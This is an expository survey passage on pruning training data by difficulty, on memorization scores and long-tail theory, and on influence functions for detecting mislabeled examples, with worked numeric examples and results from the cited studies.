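*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known rule for pruning by difficulty, which is to keep the hard examples when data is abundant and the easy ones when it is scarce. The paper derives this rule for a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" boundary labels random points, and a "student" tries to recover that boundary from the labeled points. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary, so easy examples have large margins and hard ones have small margins.

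Easy points show roughly where the boundary lies, and hard points locate it precisely. If there are few points per parameter, a student trained only on the hard ones overfits them and never finds the rough position. That position becomes easy to learn once there are many points per parameter, so further easy points are redundant. Sorscher and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 photos by EL2N and also found that it was better to keep easy examples when data was scarce and hard ones when it was plentiful.

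They also calculated how much pruning could reduce the error. When points are chosen at random, each new one adds less information than the last, and the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of points. If we instead keep the hardest points, and keep a smaller share of the pool as it grows, each kept point continues to add information. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of points kept.

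Pruning by difficulty requires an accurate ranking. If the boundary used for scoring is tilted 10° from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. With a tilt of 20°, the limit is 46%. In tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, only a few scores made it possible to discard about 20% of the data without losing accuracy. All the scores tested made imbalances between classes worse, so Sorscher and colleagues had to restore some balance by hand.

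Freese and Theunissen's clean-data results fit part of this rule. At moderate cuts on CIFAR-10, keeping the hard examples gained only about 2 percentage points over random pruning. At extreme cuts, random selection did best, and keeping the easiest examples worked better than keeping the hardest. So even when the original dataset is large, that doesn't justify keeping only hard examples if the final set is tiny. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* suggests that the sharp drop it observed at extreme cuts may occur because the highest-scoring examples leave out whole groups that appear in the test data.

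The teacher in Sorscher and colleagues' theory labels every example correctly. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adds a labeler whose boundary is tilted from the true one. The share of wrong labels is the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180°, so a tilt of 18° makes 10% of the labels wrong. A third boundary determines which examples count as hard.

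Two theorems for very large datasets compare rules that keep the same share of examples. When the scoring boundary is nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the labeler is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the labeler is poor. Easy examples are better with a poor labeler partly because it mislabels only points between its boundary and the true one, and points far from the true boundary are less likely to be there.

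Dohmatob and colleagues simulated small and large datasets, each with good and poor labels, and compared keeping hard examples with random selection. Removing data lowered the error only when the dataset was large and the labels were good. In the other three cases, keeping all the data was best.

In one ImageNet experiment, a model trained on part of the data was used to label the examples and choose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 photos, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. More training data also made the labels more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of label quality.

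"Hard" has a narrower meaning in this theory than in EL2N. In the two results above, it means only that the input lies near the scoring boundary, whatever its recorded label. A photo of an ordinary tabby labeled "dog" would count as easy, because it clearly looks like a cat, but its EL2N score would be close to the maximum. The advice to keep hard examples therefore doesn't support keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores when some labels are wrong.

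Dohmatob and colleagues also analyze a rule that keeps an example only if it is hard and its label matches the one the scoring boundary would give. They compare this to LIMO and s1, two small collections of difficult math problems with carefully selected solutions. A language model with 32 billion parameters scored 56.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition after training on 1,000 examples chosen for s1, and 53.3% after training on the pool of 59,000 they came from. The competition had 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem. But on the hardest questions, the score was 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples from another collection and 64.9% after training on a million from a third. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already strong on typical problems and weak on the hardest ones. That explanation fits their theory, but the collections differ in more than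 size.

### Dropping the hardest examples instead

If wrong labels gather at the top of the ranking, an obvious fix is to prune from the top. Freese and Theunissen tried this by reversing both rankings on their noisy datasets. Accuracy no longer collapsed, and it rose at first as pruning removed the mislabeled examples. On the digits and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N did about as well as the ideal of removing every mislabeled example first and then pruning at random.

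Horváth and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how much data is pruned. They changed the labels of the CIFAR-10 photos with the largest gradients, then removed the photos ranked hardest by AUM. The table compares this with random pruning.

| Share kept | 10% wrong: random | 10% wrong: easiest | 25% wrong: random | 25% wrong: easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 75.7% | 87.2% |
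| 50% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 76.1% | 85.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.7% |

When a quarter of the labels were wrong, removing the hardest quarter of the examples raised accuracy to 87.2%, compared with 74.9% for training on all the data. Few errors remained after that, so further pruning mostly removed correct examples, starting with the hardest. When 10% of the labels were wrong, keeping the easiest examples was no better than keeping a random selection by the time half the data had been removed.

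When 25% of the labels in the full dataset were wrong, only 0.1% were wrong in the smallest set, the easiest quarter. A rule that favored examples with a low loss left 0.05% wrong but reached only 77.4% accuracy. A rule that favored examples of medium difficulty left 3.6% wrong but reached 85.9%. Its errors were a few dozen times as common as those in the easiest quarter, but they did less damage than losing nearly all the informative examples.

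Park and colleagues found the same drawback with human labels. When they kept the 20% of CIFAR-10 with the lowest loss, only 0.1% of the remaining labels were wrong, but SOP+ reached 77.6% accuracy, about 10 points less than with a random subset. Part of that gap may arise because SOP+ can correct some of the wrong labels in a random subset, so it gains less from removing them. Low-loss selection did slightly better than random selection on CIFAR-100, where 40% of the human labels were wrong, with 48.5% accuracy compared with 46.5%.

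How much to remove therefore depends on how many labels are wrong, which is usually unknown. Horváth and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels by counting the photos for which three small models each assigned the recorded label a probability below one half. Their estimate was 23% when the true share was 25%, but about one in eight of the photos they counted was correctly labeled.

Some datasets have no clear group of errors to remove. Food-101 contains photos of 101 dishes, many of which are easy to confuse. When Horváth and colleagues kept half of it without adding any errors, training on a random half gave 82.7% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the easiest half and 74.2% for the hardest half.

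Average accuracy can also hide the harm to small groups when pruning the hardest examples removes rare ones along with mislabeled ones. If hairless dogs make up one in 10,000 test photos, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

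## Memorization scores and rare examples

Difficulty scores don't show what changes when a model trains on an example. The memorization score does, by comparing models trained with the example and without it. Feldman defines it as

mem(i) = P(a model trained on D predicts yᵢ) − P(a model trained on D − {i} predicts yᵢ),

where D is the training set, and yᵢ is the recorded label of example *i*. Both predictions are for the input of that same example. The probabilities reflect random variation between training runs, such as different starting parameters. Suppose many training runs on the pet collection gave these results:

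| Photo | Recorded label | Predicts label if trained on it | Predicts label if not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tabby | cat | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Hairless dog | dog | 97% | 12% | 0.85 |
| Mislabeled tabby | dog | 95% | 2% | 0.93 |

The ordinary tabby scores zero because the model can learn its label from other photos. The hairless dog and the mislabeled tabby both score high, as they do on EL2N, because neither formula uses the true class.

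*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the memorization score as an example's influence on itself. Training on an example almost always makes the model more likely to predict that example's label, even if the label is wrong, so the score is rarely negative. Its sign therefore can't show whether an example is harmful, unlike the sign of a leave-one-out value.

The loss on a mislabeled example falls once a model has trained long enough to fit the wrong label. The memorization score fixes this weakness. If models fit nearly every training example, a model that trained on an example will almost always get it right, so the score is roughly the chance that a model gets the example wrong without having trained on it. That chance stays high for a wrong label however long training lasts, but it still measures how difficult the example is.

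### Estimating the score with a few thousand models

Measuring the score directly means retraining many times without each example. For 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1, this would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, need only a few thousand:

1. Choose a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this 4,000 times for CIFAR-100, or 2,000 times for ImageNet.
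3. For each example, find how often the models that trained on it predict its label, and how often the other models do.
4. Subtract the second share from the first.

The method is efficient because each model helps estimate every example's score. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 have trained on a given photo and 1,200 have not. Feldman and Zhang's error bound then limits the typical error of an estimate to about 0.035, or 0.05 with 2,000 models.

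These estimates describe an example's effect in a random 70% of the data, which can differ from its effect in the full set. The two nearly identical photos of the hairless dog in the earlier example would both have a true score near zero. But about 30% of the subsets that contain the first photo lack the second. If the first photo scores 0.85 in those subsets and zero in the others, its estimate is about 0.25.

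Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but it found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. Most of the memorization had happened in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every example.

Other substitutes need only one training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one that averages an example's loss over all epochs. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to a trained network's internal signals and records how much makes a prediction unstable. Examples that need little noise tend to have high memorization scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. None of these scores requires the true label, so a substitute that closely matches the memorization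 score also mixes rare examples with mislabeled ones.

### Why one example can matter to a whole group

Models that do well on standard image collections often fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones. Feldman's long-tail theory explains why this can be the best strategy. It treats the data as a mixture of many groups, such as dogs of one breed photographed from one angle. All members of a group share a true label, but the learner doesn't know how common each group is, and for many groups it can't work out the label from the rest of the data.

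A singleton is the only member of its group in the training set. If the learner doesn't fit a singleton's label, it is likely to get the rest of the group wrong too, and the cost is the share of future inputs that belong to that group. The learner can estimate this share. A group with frequency α has a chance of nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once among *n* examples. Weighting each possible frequency by that chance gives the expected frequency of a singleton's group:

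τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where E is an average over the frequencies a group might have. When all labels are correct, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons not fitted).

The simplest version of the theorem treats each group as a single input that can occur repeatedly. For groups of similar but distinct photos, the result also requires that fitting one member changes the predictions for the others. Feldman proves that this condition holds for some linear classifiers and argues that it is likely to hold for neural networks.

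Guessing on singletons can raise the error rate substantially. In a Zipf distribution, the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 such groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/*n*. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that can only guess on the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of about 15%.

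Nearly all of this loss in accuracy comes from groups with a frequency near 1/*n*. Much rarer groups also produce singletons, but memorizing them barely improves accuracy. One of Feldman's examples, scaled to 10,000 pet photos, has 5,000 groups that each make up one in 10,000 photos, and 50 million groups that each make up one in 100 million. The training set would contain about 1,840 singletons from the more common groups and 5,000 from the rarer ones. The groups behind the 1,840 make up 18% of all future photos, while those behind the 5,000 make up only 0.005%. But each of these groups has contributed just one photo, so the learner can't distinguish the useful singletons and has to memorize all 6,840 to benefit from the 1,840.

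### When the data cannot show which label is wrong

Feldman extends the theorem to wrong labels by multiplying the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin. The margin is the chance that the recorded label is correct, given the rest of the data, minus the chance that the most likely alternative is correct. If those chances are 90% and 5%, the margin is 0.85. As long as the margin is positive, the best strategy is to fit the label, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong.

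Suppose the pet collection's only photo of a sphynx, a hairless cat, has the label "dog", and no other photo shows which class such an animal belongs to. The data would look the same if the label were right. A learning algorithm's behavior depends only on the data it receives, so it must treat the photo the same way in either case. If it memorizes the correct label on the hairless dog because most such labels are right, the same reason applies to the wrong label on the sphynx.

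We can write the choice as a simple calculation. Let *q* be the chance that a singleton's label is valid, *g* the gain in accuracy from training on it if it is, and *h* the harm if it isn't. Keeping the singleton is better on average when

qg > (1 − q)h.

Suppose a hypothetical collection has 100 singletons that look equally trustworthy, and each valid one adds 0.01 percentage points of accuracy while each wrong one subtracts 0.02. If *q* is 0.9, keeping all 100 gains 0.9 points from the valid labels and loses 0.2 from the wrong ones, so the learner should keep them all, including about ten errors. If *q* is 0.6, keeping them gains 0.6 points and loses 0.8, so the learner should drop them all, including about 60 valid examples. The break-even point is a *q* of two thirds. In Feldman's model with two classes, where the learner could otherwise only guess, *g* and *h* are equal and the break-even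 point is one half.

The mislabeled tabby is a different case because the collection has many other tabbies labeled "cat". Feldman points out that when a mislabeled example's group has many other members, the learner can infer the correct label from them, so memorizing the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful. This means *q* is low for the tabby. But its memorization score is as high as the hairless dog's, so the score can fail to distinguish two examples even when the rest of the data would.

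Real networks also seem to store both kinds of example in overlapping ways. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which removing the neurons associated with memorization left the network unable to reproduce the noisy labels but also made it less accurate on new data.

### Removing memorized examples from ImageNet

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images. About 32% of ImageNet's training photos had estimated memorization scores of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random photos. The photos with scores near 1 were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled images. As a group, the memorized photos helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though some were mislabeled. This doesn't show that every memorized photo helped, and removing only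 the mislabeled ones might have raised accuracy.

The theory also predicts that some memorized examples should each help with a few similar test examples. To look for them, Feldman and Zhang used the same trained models to estimate each training photo's influence on each test photo, meaning how much including the training photo raises the chance of classifying the test photo correctly. They selected same-class pairs with an influence of at least 0.15 in which the training photo's memorization score was at least 0.25.

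| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test photos in the pairs | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test photos with only one such training photo | 774 | 1,298 |

In most of the ImageNet cases, only one training photo had a large influence on the test photo, as the theory predicts for singletons. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang retrained without the 964 training photos that appeared in the pairs. Test accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as it fell when they removed 11,000 random photos. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test photos in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

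Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people collected the photos. When the influence was above 0.4, the two photos were almost always near duplicates or from the same set, and CIFAR-100 has many near duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were unrelated photos of similar subjects.

The experiment also doesn't explain most memorized photos. Roughly 400,000 ImageNet training photos scored at least 0.3, but no more than 1,641 can appear in the pairs. Many of the rest may be rare photos with no close match in the much smaller test set, or photos whose influence was below the cutoff. Others may be mislabeled. The survey *SoK* (2023) makes the related point that models probably memorize all examples from the tail of a distribution, but only some of those examples significantly affect any test example.

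Results for text are similar. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) estimated memorization with gradient-based self-influence instead of training thousands of models. On SST-2, a collection of movie review sentences labeled by sentiment, removing the most memorized 30% of training examples lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points, more than removing random examples did. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) compared a linear model, which can't memorize rare examples, with a network of 66 million parameters. Removing the most memorized examples shrank the network's advantage, as expected, but only slightly.

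Training methods that limit memorization provide further, less direct evidence. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the trained model. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photos of house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, which vary less. Private training also adds noise to the model's updates, so reduced memorization may not explain the whole drop.

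Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that limiting memorization can raise or lower test accuracy. They assigned each training image an extra random label and trained a small added layer to predict it from the network's internal features. If the layer succeeded, the features could identify individual images, so the researchers penalized the network for the layer's success. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 even a weak penalty lowered it. They suggest that memorization helps when a training set has too few examples of many patterns. Their ImageNet result doesn't contradict Feldman and Zhang's, because a network can store details that identify an image without needing them to predict its class.

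In some datasets, removing the most memorized examples improves the model. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Their score measures how much better a model matches an image to its caption after training on that pair. In one test with 5,000 pairs, the score averaged 0.59 for the 500 with wrong captions and 0.44 for the rest. Unusual images with accurate captions also scored high, but removing the most memorized pairs still made the model generalize better. In terms of the earlier calculation, the harm from wrong captions probably outweighed the gain from rare images. On ImageNet, the gain from rare images outweighed the harm from wrong labels.

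### Atypical examples, noisy examples and outside information

Feldman's limit applies to a learner that has only the dataset and general assumptions about how common groups and errors are. A learner that knew each group's frequency could ignore the 5,000 nearly useless singletons in the earlier example. More data can also help, since several new photos of sphynxes labeled "cat" would expose the mistake.

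Relabeling works the same way. Suppose a singleton's label has a 90% chance of being valid, and a second annotator, who is right 95% of the time on such photos, labels it independently. With two classes, agreement raises the chance to 99.4%, while disagreement lowers it to 32%. Given the gain and harm assumed earlier, we should keep the photo if the labels agree and drop it if they disagree. A trusted source could establish whether any single photo's label is valid, whatever the photo's memorization score.

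Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, treat atypical and noisy examples as two different long tails. They illustrate the difference with a lobster against a cluttered background, which requires better feature learning or more varied training images, and a crab labeled "lobster", which requires a corrected label. They argue that existing theories often treat noise as a kind of atypicality, which leads people to filter out valid rare examples or train harder on corrupted ones.

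D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate atypical examples from mislabeled ones by giving the model more information about each image. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the examples were atypical and another 20% had shuffled labels, then ranked the examples by the probability the model gave to the recorded label. In ordinary training, the atypical and mislabeled groups overlapped more and more until, by the end, the ranking couldn't separate them.

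When D'souza and colleagues added randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, the atypical examples rose in the ranking while the noisy ones stayed near the bottom. Late in training, the model began to memorize the noisy labels, and the two groups partly overlapped again. Changing only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities, from the fourth epoch on, kept the two groups separate throughout training. This also gave the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but changing all the images worked better on CIFAR-100.

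These tests were easier than Feldman's problem. In one version of the data, an "atypical" image was an ordinary photo that appeared once, while typical ones appeared twice. The shuffled labels were also on randomly chosen images, so most errors probably had many correctly labeled neighbors, like the mislabeled tabby. If the only sphynx photo were labeled "dog", flipping and cropping it would produce more pictures of a hairless cat with the same wrong label.

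## Influence functions and the direction of an example's effect

The memorization score measures how an example changes the model's answer on that same example, so it is almost never negative. An influence function estimates how an example changes any quantity we choose, such as the loss on a particular test photo, and its sign gives the direction of the change. It needs only one trained model because it uses gradients to estimate the change instead of retraining.

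### From an example's weight to a test loss

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The standard derivation, which *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* sets out, gives one example, *j*, a little extra weight. Training then minimizes

average loss + ε × (loss on example *j*),

where ε is a small number. Three steps lead from this extra weight to a change in the loss on a test example:

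1. At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds εgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example *j*, so the minimum has to move.
2. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of parameters. At the new minimum the two changes cancel, so HΔ = −εgⱼ and Δ = −εH⁻¹gⱼ.
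3. By the chain rule, this move changes the test loss by g_test · Δ, where g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test example.

Dividing by ε gives the influence of example *j* on the test example:

influence = −g_test · H⁻¹gⱼ.

If the influence is positive, extra weight on example *j* raises the test loss, so positive means harmful here. Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one corresponds to setting ε to −1/*n*, and the predicted change in the test loss is −influence/*n*.

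The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how sharply the average loss curves. A small move in the parameters is enough to cancel the extra pull from example *j* where the loss curves sharply, but they have to move a long way where it is almost flat. If two parameters don't interact and have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a pull of 1 on each moves the first by 0.1 and the second by 10.

### Four numbers and two test cases

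Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Its training data are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and its loss on an example *x* is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 1. There, the gradient of the loss, θ − x, is 1 for each 0 and −3 for the 4. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1.

| Test case | Its gradient | Influence of the 4 | Influence of each 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +3 | −1 |
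| 4 | −3 | −9 | +3 |

Extra weight on the 4 increases the prediction, which raises the loss on a test case at 0 and lowers it on a test case at 4.

Self-influence is the estimated effect of an example on its own loss. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and write it as gⱼ · H⁻¹gⱼ. This score is 9 for the 4 and 1 for each 0, but it can't show whether the 4 is an error. If the numbers are daily rainfall in centimeters, the 4 could be a typing mistake or the only storm in the record, and its score would be 9 either way.

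The sign depends on the target. If a share *s* of the test cases are 4s and the rest are 0s, the average influence of the 4 is

3(1 − s) − 9s = 3 − 12s.

The 4 is harmful if *s* is below one quarter and helpful if *s* is above one quarter. One quarter is also the share of 4s in the training data, so the sign shows whether storms are more or less common in the target than in the training set.

Removing the 4 sets ε to −1/4, so the predicted change in the loss on a test case at 0 is −0.75. The mean actually falls to 0 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The prediction has the right sign but is 50% too large, the net result of two errors that partly cancel. The formula predicts that the parameter will fall by 0.75, but it falls by 1 because fewer examples remain in the average. The formula also assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant, but the loss flattens as θ approaches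 0.

### Approximations for large models

An image network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries, which is too large to store or invert directly. The inverse may also be unreliable. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) notes that most of a neural network's curvature values lie near zero, where a small error in the estimate becomes a large error in the inverse. Some are negative, so the trained parameters are not at a true minimum. A common fix is to add a constant to every curvature value, but in the paper's image experiments the lowest value was about −5, and the constants usually added were far too small to offset it.

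The simplest approximation drops the Hessian and the minus sign, leaving the dot product g_test · gⱼ, so a positive value means that the example helps. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared scores with and without the Hessian on small artificial datasets with some wrong labels. Both scores separated the mislabeled examples from the correct ones when the model was linear, but only the dot product did so with a small neural network.

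TracIn computes the dot product on several copies of the model saved during training. A training step on example *j* with step size η moves the parameters by −ηgⱼ, which lowers the test loss by about η(g_test · gⱼ). TracIn adds up these estimates across these copies. When the test example is *j* itself, the sum is the self-influence score that Anand and colleagues used.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. In the four-number example, the cosine similarity between the gradients for the 4 and a test case at 0 is −1, and it would still be −1 if the 4 were 400.

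EK-FAC uses an approximate Hessian that treats each layer separately. It builds a layer's curvature from two smaller tables, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the resulting curvature values. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has a million entries, compared with a trillion for that layer's part of the Hessian.

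### What the sign shows for a photo

The dot product is easiest to interpret in the last layer of a classifier, which turns a list of features, h, into a score for each class. For two examples, it splits into two factors:

g_test · gⱼ = (h_test · hⱼ) × (e_test · eⱼ),

where e is the list of prediction errors that EL2N uses. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, analyzed this case. If the two examples have the same recorded label, the second factor can't be negative. If their labels differ, both factors can have either sign, and small changes in the model can flip the result.

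Take the tabby mislabeled "dog", with errors (0.9, −0.95, 0.05), and a correctly labeled test photo of another tabby, with errors (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The second factor is

−0.09 − 0.0475 + 0.0025 = −0.135.

The two tabbies have similar features, so the first factor is positive and the dot product is negative. The mislabeled photo therefore makes the model worse at classifying tabbies.

The correctly labeled hairless dog has the same errors. If the model mistakes it for a cat because its features resemble a cat's, the photo also gets a negative score on the test tabby. On a test photo of another hairless dog that the model gets wrong in the same way, the second factor is 1.715, so the training photo gets a large positive score. A target with no hairless dogs could therefore make both training photos look harmful. Even a target that includes them may not clearly distinguish the two photos,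 because the mislabeled tabby can also push the model toward answering "dog" for hairless dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues found that scores between examples of different classes were mostly noise. They therefore averaged each training example's scores separately for each class in a correctly labeled reference set, then used the lowest average. For the mislabeled tabby, that would probably be its average on cats. In tests on text with deliberately changed labels, this method improved error detection for the dot product, TracIn and the Hessian-based score. But it would also tend to flag the hairless dog, whose score on cats is low too.

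The method didn't improve cosine similarity. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a few reference examples with very large gradients can dominate an average of dot products, and cosine similarity removes this problem by scaling every gradient to the same length. However, mislabeled training examples also tend to have large gradients, so scaling them discards evidence of mislabeling. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scaling only the reference gradients.

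### Searching for wrong labels

Researchers looking for wrong labels often used self-influence at first, reasoning that a model can fit a wrong label only by memorizing it. Kim, Kim and Yang (*GEX*, 2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 10% random label errors, and on human-labeled versions with many more errors. The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting wrong labels.

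| Score | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence, TracIn | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Self-influence, partial Hessian | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| EL2N | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| GEX | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The partial Hessian keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. Both gradient-based versions did worse than EL2N, which takes less compute. Kim and colleagues argue that squaring gradients tends to produce a single cluster of scores, which makes correct and mislabeled examples harder to tell apart.

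GEX scores examples without using gradients. It trains the finished model a little further, saves several copies and averages the squared change in each example's loss across them. The loss on a typical photo stays low, while the loss on a memorized one changes a lot.

The same study also pruned clean data by removing the examples with the lowest self-influence, and GEX performed about as well as EL2N and forgetting counts. A high score was therefore a reason to suspect an example when the labels were noisy but to keep it when they were clean.

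Signed scores don't always do better than unsigned ones. Yang and colleagues removed the 5% of examples that each method rated most harmful from five image datasets with human label errors, then retrained. Average accuracy was 80.9% with no removal, 80.1% with TracIn, 81.3% with EK-FAC and 82.3% with the dot product from the final model. The self-influence version of TracIn, which is unsigned, reached 82.5%. The only method that did better was Yang and colleagues' own ensemble, at 82.9%, which averages dot products over randomly altered copies of the model. When wrong labels are the main problem, an unsigned score can apparently find enough of them to be useful.

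*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* tests signed scores when the errors are concentrated in one class. For handwritten digits, the researchers kept only 4s and 9s and relabeled 20% of the 9s as 4s, so about 10% of all labels were wrong. They averaged each training example's influence over all the test digits that the model misclassified. Almost 90% of the mislabeled examples scored above 0.5, compared with 0.4% of the correctly labeled ones, so roughly 96% of the examples flagged at that threshold would be errors.

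The results were weaker for chest X-rays, where the researchers changed 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative. Mislabeled scans scored higher on average, but many correctly labeled ones also had high scores. For single test images, the ten most harmful training digits all had changed labels, but only three of the ten most harmful scans did.

The X-ray task was harder, and the approximation was cruder. The digit experiment used a small network and estimated the curvature for each parameter separately. The X-ray experiment used the full Hessian of the last layer but ignored the other layers. The X-ray result therefore doesn't show whether the method failed because of the images, the model or the approximation.

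Correctly labeled examples can also be harmful when nobody has changed any labels. In the same study, a model trained on the original digits misread a 4 as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training examples were 2s that looked like that 4, and all six had harmful scores. The model learned from them what a 2 looks like, which hurt its prediction on this unusual 4.

### Which layers reveal harmful examples

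Using only some layers saves computation, but the choice of layers can affect which examples look harmful. A 2022 study of language models recommended the first layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested that recommendation in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, using four language models and eight collections of language tasks to which they had added wrong labels. They fine-tuned each model, scored the training examples separately for each group of layers, removed the 30% with the worst scores and fine-tuned again. They ran each setting with ten random seeds.

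In the larger models, early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually worked best, and the final classification layer was generally the worst. For Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, the best choice of layers gave accuracy 10% to 15% higher than the worst. The best setting was DataInf, a fast approximation of the Hessian-based score, on layers 8 to 15. In RoBERTa-Large, a smaller model, DataInf worked best on the last group of attention layers.

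The method failed on Llama 3.2 1B, where no choice of layers or score did better than removing examples at random, even when the removed group contained many mislabeled examples. Mislabeled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so the method scored many of them as especially helpful. A score far from zero in either direction was a better sign of a wrong label than a negative score.

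The way researchers combine the scores also affects the results. In an average, large positive and negative scores can cancel, or one extreme score can outweigh the rest. Vitel and Chhabra also tried voting. For each layer and each correctly answered validation example, they gave the most votes to the training example ranked most harmful, one fewer to the next, and so on. On Mistral, voting improved DataInf and TracIn but made cosine similarity worse. It also moved TracIn on the classification layer from 12th place among the settings to joint first, so that layer's poor results came partly from averaging.

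The settings that removed more wrong labels tended to produce more accurate models. On Mistral, the rank correlation between wrong labels removed and model accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 with averaging, depending on the score. With voting, it was 0.8 to 0.9 for every score except cosine similarity. The correlation is imperfect, so removing more wrong labels doesn't guarantee a more accurate model.

### Why estimates can differ from retraining

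The original derivation assumes a single minimum that moves smoothly as an example's weight changes. Schioppa and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, reweighting an example creates another such point nearby, and the formula describes how to reach it. But retraining a neural network may lead to a different point.

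To follow training itself, let dₜ be the rate at which the parameters after *t* steps change with the extra weight on example *j*. One more step gives

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − η(gⱼ + Hdₜ),

where gⱼ and H are measured at step *t*. TracIn leaves out the term Hdₜ, which describes how earlier changes affect later steps.

In the four-number example, suppose training continues from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1 and slightly more weight on the 4. The values of *d* are then 0.3, 0.57, 0.81 and so on, approaching 3, the value given by the influence function. Without the missing term, *d* would keep growing by 0.3 at every step. If the curvature were negative, the term would make small differences grow exponentially.

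Schioppa and colleagues observed such growth in BERT, a language model, and in an image network. They continued training from a saved copy, giving slightly more weight to 16 examples and keeping the data in the same order. The distance from the original training path grew roughly exponentially with the sum of the step sizes.

They then tested how long influence scores remain accurate. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the image network, it started lower and also declined. They conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of brief further training, but not of retraining from scratch.

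To answer the objection that the scores are therefore useless, they propose a way to correct a model's errors with only a short period of training. For each misclassified test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, relabeled them with the test example's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. As a control, they did the same with random training examples whose label was that same wrong answer. The influential examples worked much better than the random ones for BERT on movie reviews. On CIFAR-10, using influential examples instead of random ones raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps needed by 6%.

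Most of the labels changed in this experiment were already correct, so the repair worked by adding errors. This result shows that the scores found examples with a strong effect on a prediction but didn't identify mistakes in the data.

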